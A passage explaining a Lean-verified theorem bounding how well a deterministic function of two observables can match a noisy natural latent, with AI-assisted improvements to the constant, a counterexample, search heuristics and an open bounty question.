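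On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. He had spent about a month working on it with AI models. The theorem covers two observables with any finite number of values. There is a constant C such that, for every joint distribution, some function f of X1 and X2 satisfies

**I(X1;X2|f) + H(f|X1) + H(f|X2) ≤ C × [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ]**

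for every latent Λ. The same C works however many values the observables have.

A reader who trusts the Lean checker still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. One commenter had independently formalized the conjecture, without AI, before Lorell's post appeared. Lorell's proof also established that version after a few adjustments.

The first value of C was very large, and contributors soon lowered it:

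| Value of C | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 9 | The invalid proof of 2025 |
| 1771 | Lorell's Lean proof, also checked against the independent formal statement |
| 698 | Lean proof produced with the AI model Claude Fable; a separate rebuild with Claude Opus 5 passed, although the main theorem in the files still used 1771 |
| 96 | Submitted as a Lean proof; no separate check reported |
| At least 1.948 | A commenter's lower bound; no separate check reported |

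The best possible constant therefore appears to lie between 1.948 and 96. Lorell expects a value between 2 and 5. The thermometer example would raise the lower bound to about 2.0, but only if no function of the readings does better than rounding.

With C = 96, the theorem is not useful for the two coins, because it only guarantees a function with a total error of at most 26 bits, and a constant achieves 0.531 bits. It becomes useful when the observables share much more information. Suppose that two long recordings share 10,000 bits, that each also has at least 10,000 private bits, and that a noisy latent has a total error of 5 bits. Constants and copies have errors of at least 10,000 bits, but the theorem guarantees a function with an error of at most 480 bits.

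The original bounty concerned the largest of the three errors rather than their sum. If all three noisy errors are at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each of the function's errors is at most 288ε. By this measure, the best function of the two coins is "both heads", whose largest error is 0.234 bits. A noisy latent can reduce all three errors to about 0.090 bits, so the ratio is 2.6.

Another contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The Lean proofs cover strong redundancy, weak redundancy and the conditions between them.

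### Why the mediation error cannot be held fixed

One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the function must have no more mediation error than the noisy latent, while its redundancy error may be larger by at most a constant factor. A counterexample on the two coins, generated with Claude Opus 5, rules this out.

Let Λ equal X1 with probability t and be blank otherwise, with the choice made independently of the coins. The coins remain dependent only when Λ is blank, so the mediation error is (1 − t) × 0.531 bits. X1 determines everything in Λ except the random choice between copy and blank, so the only redundancy error comes from X2 and is t × 0.469 bits.

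A function with no more mediation error than Λ cannot be constant, because a constant leaves the full 0.531 bits. Any nonconstant function has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. The four outcomes can be arranged in a circle, HH, HT, TT, TH, so that neighbours share the result of one coin. If a function takes different values on two neighbours, the coin they share does not determine its value, which adds ½ × 0.469 = 0.234 bits to the redundancy error. A nonconstant function changes value at least twice around the circle, which gives the bound.

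At t = 0.01, the noisy latent has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits, and the best allowed function has an error 100 times as large. The ratio of the two errors is 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0.

The noisy latent gains this advantage by mixing functions. If an independent random draw determines which of two functions a latent equals, and the latent includes the result of the draw, each of its errors is the weighted average of the two functions' errors. Noisy latents can therefore reach every weighted average of a constant's errors and a copy's errors, while deterministic functions of the two coins can reach only a few separate combinations of errors.

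Allowing the function slightly more mediation error than Λ removes the problem. With 0.01 bits of slack, the constant is allowed for every t up to 0.019, and the ratio in this example never exceeds 53. Comparing total errors also removes the problem. At t = 0.01, the total is 0.530 bits for the noisy latent and 0.531 bits for the constant.

A search that limits mediation error and then minimizes redundancy error can end up with a much larger redundancy error if it considers only deterministic latents. With the weighted loss from the previous section, where w is the weight on mediation error, the theorem implies that the best deterministic latent's loss is at most C · max(w, 1/w) times the best noisy latent's. For w = 99 and C = 96, this factor is about 9,500. Whether one constant works for all weights is an open question.

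### From existence to a search

Lorell's proof shows that a good function exists but gives no practical way to find one. Trying every grouping of the outcomes is feasible only for very small observables.

A researcher can still use the theorem to decide whether to look for a better function than the constant and the copies. She can optimize a noisy latent by gradient descent and multiply its total error by 96. If the result is below the errors of the constant and the copies, a better function must exist. Conversely, if every function has a total error of at least D, no noisy latent can have a total error below D/96.

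She has only heuristics for the next step. In one, taken from the failed proof, she can start from a resampled latent, lower the errors until they can't be reduced further, and then merge latent values that give nearly the same distribution for X1. Without a valid first step, the result has no guarantee of quality.

A second heuristic restricts the fixed-entropy search from the previous section to functions f of the data and sets the entropy to I(X;Λ) for a noisy latent Λ. If f matched Λ's information about both observables, f's errors would equal Λ's. An exact match is often impossible because functions of small observables have only a few possible entropies.

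### Whether a largest redundant latent always exists

Wentworth and Lorell use the word *redund* for a latent with low stochastic redundancy errors, whether or not it mediates. In May 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, with small constant factors, that any two observables have a redund Ω that is nearly determined by the data and contains almost everything any other redund reveals about them. The new theorem does not settle this separate question. A proof would also have settled the question about noisy latents, and they expected it to simplify the numerical search for natural latents.

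If the redundancy errors are exactly zero, the label of the graph piece containing the data is such an Ω, because every redund depends on the data only through that label. A commenter on the bounty post sketched a reason to doubt the approximate version. If two coins disagree once in 1,000 tosses, a copy of the first coin is a redund with an error of 0.011 bits. If the observables are instead 1,000 independent pairs of such coins, with all the first coins in X1 and all the second coins in X2, a copy of any single first coin is still a redund with the same error.

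Ω would have to contain nearly all of the information in each of these 1,000 copies. If it recorded all of them, its redundancy error would be 11.4 bits. Adding more pairs would raise that error further, while the error of each single copy would stay at 0.011 bits. The commenter did not rule out a different Ω that avoids this growth. One suggested fix is to let the permitted error grow with the amount of shared information in Ω.
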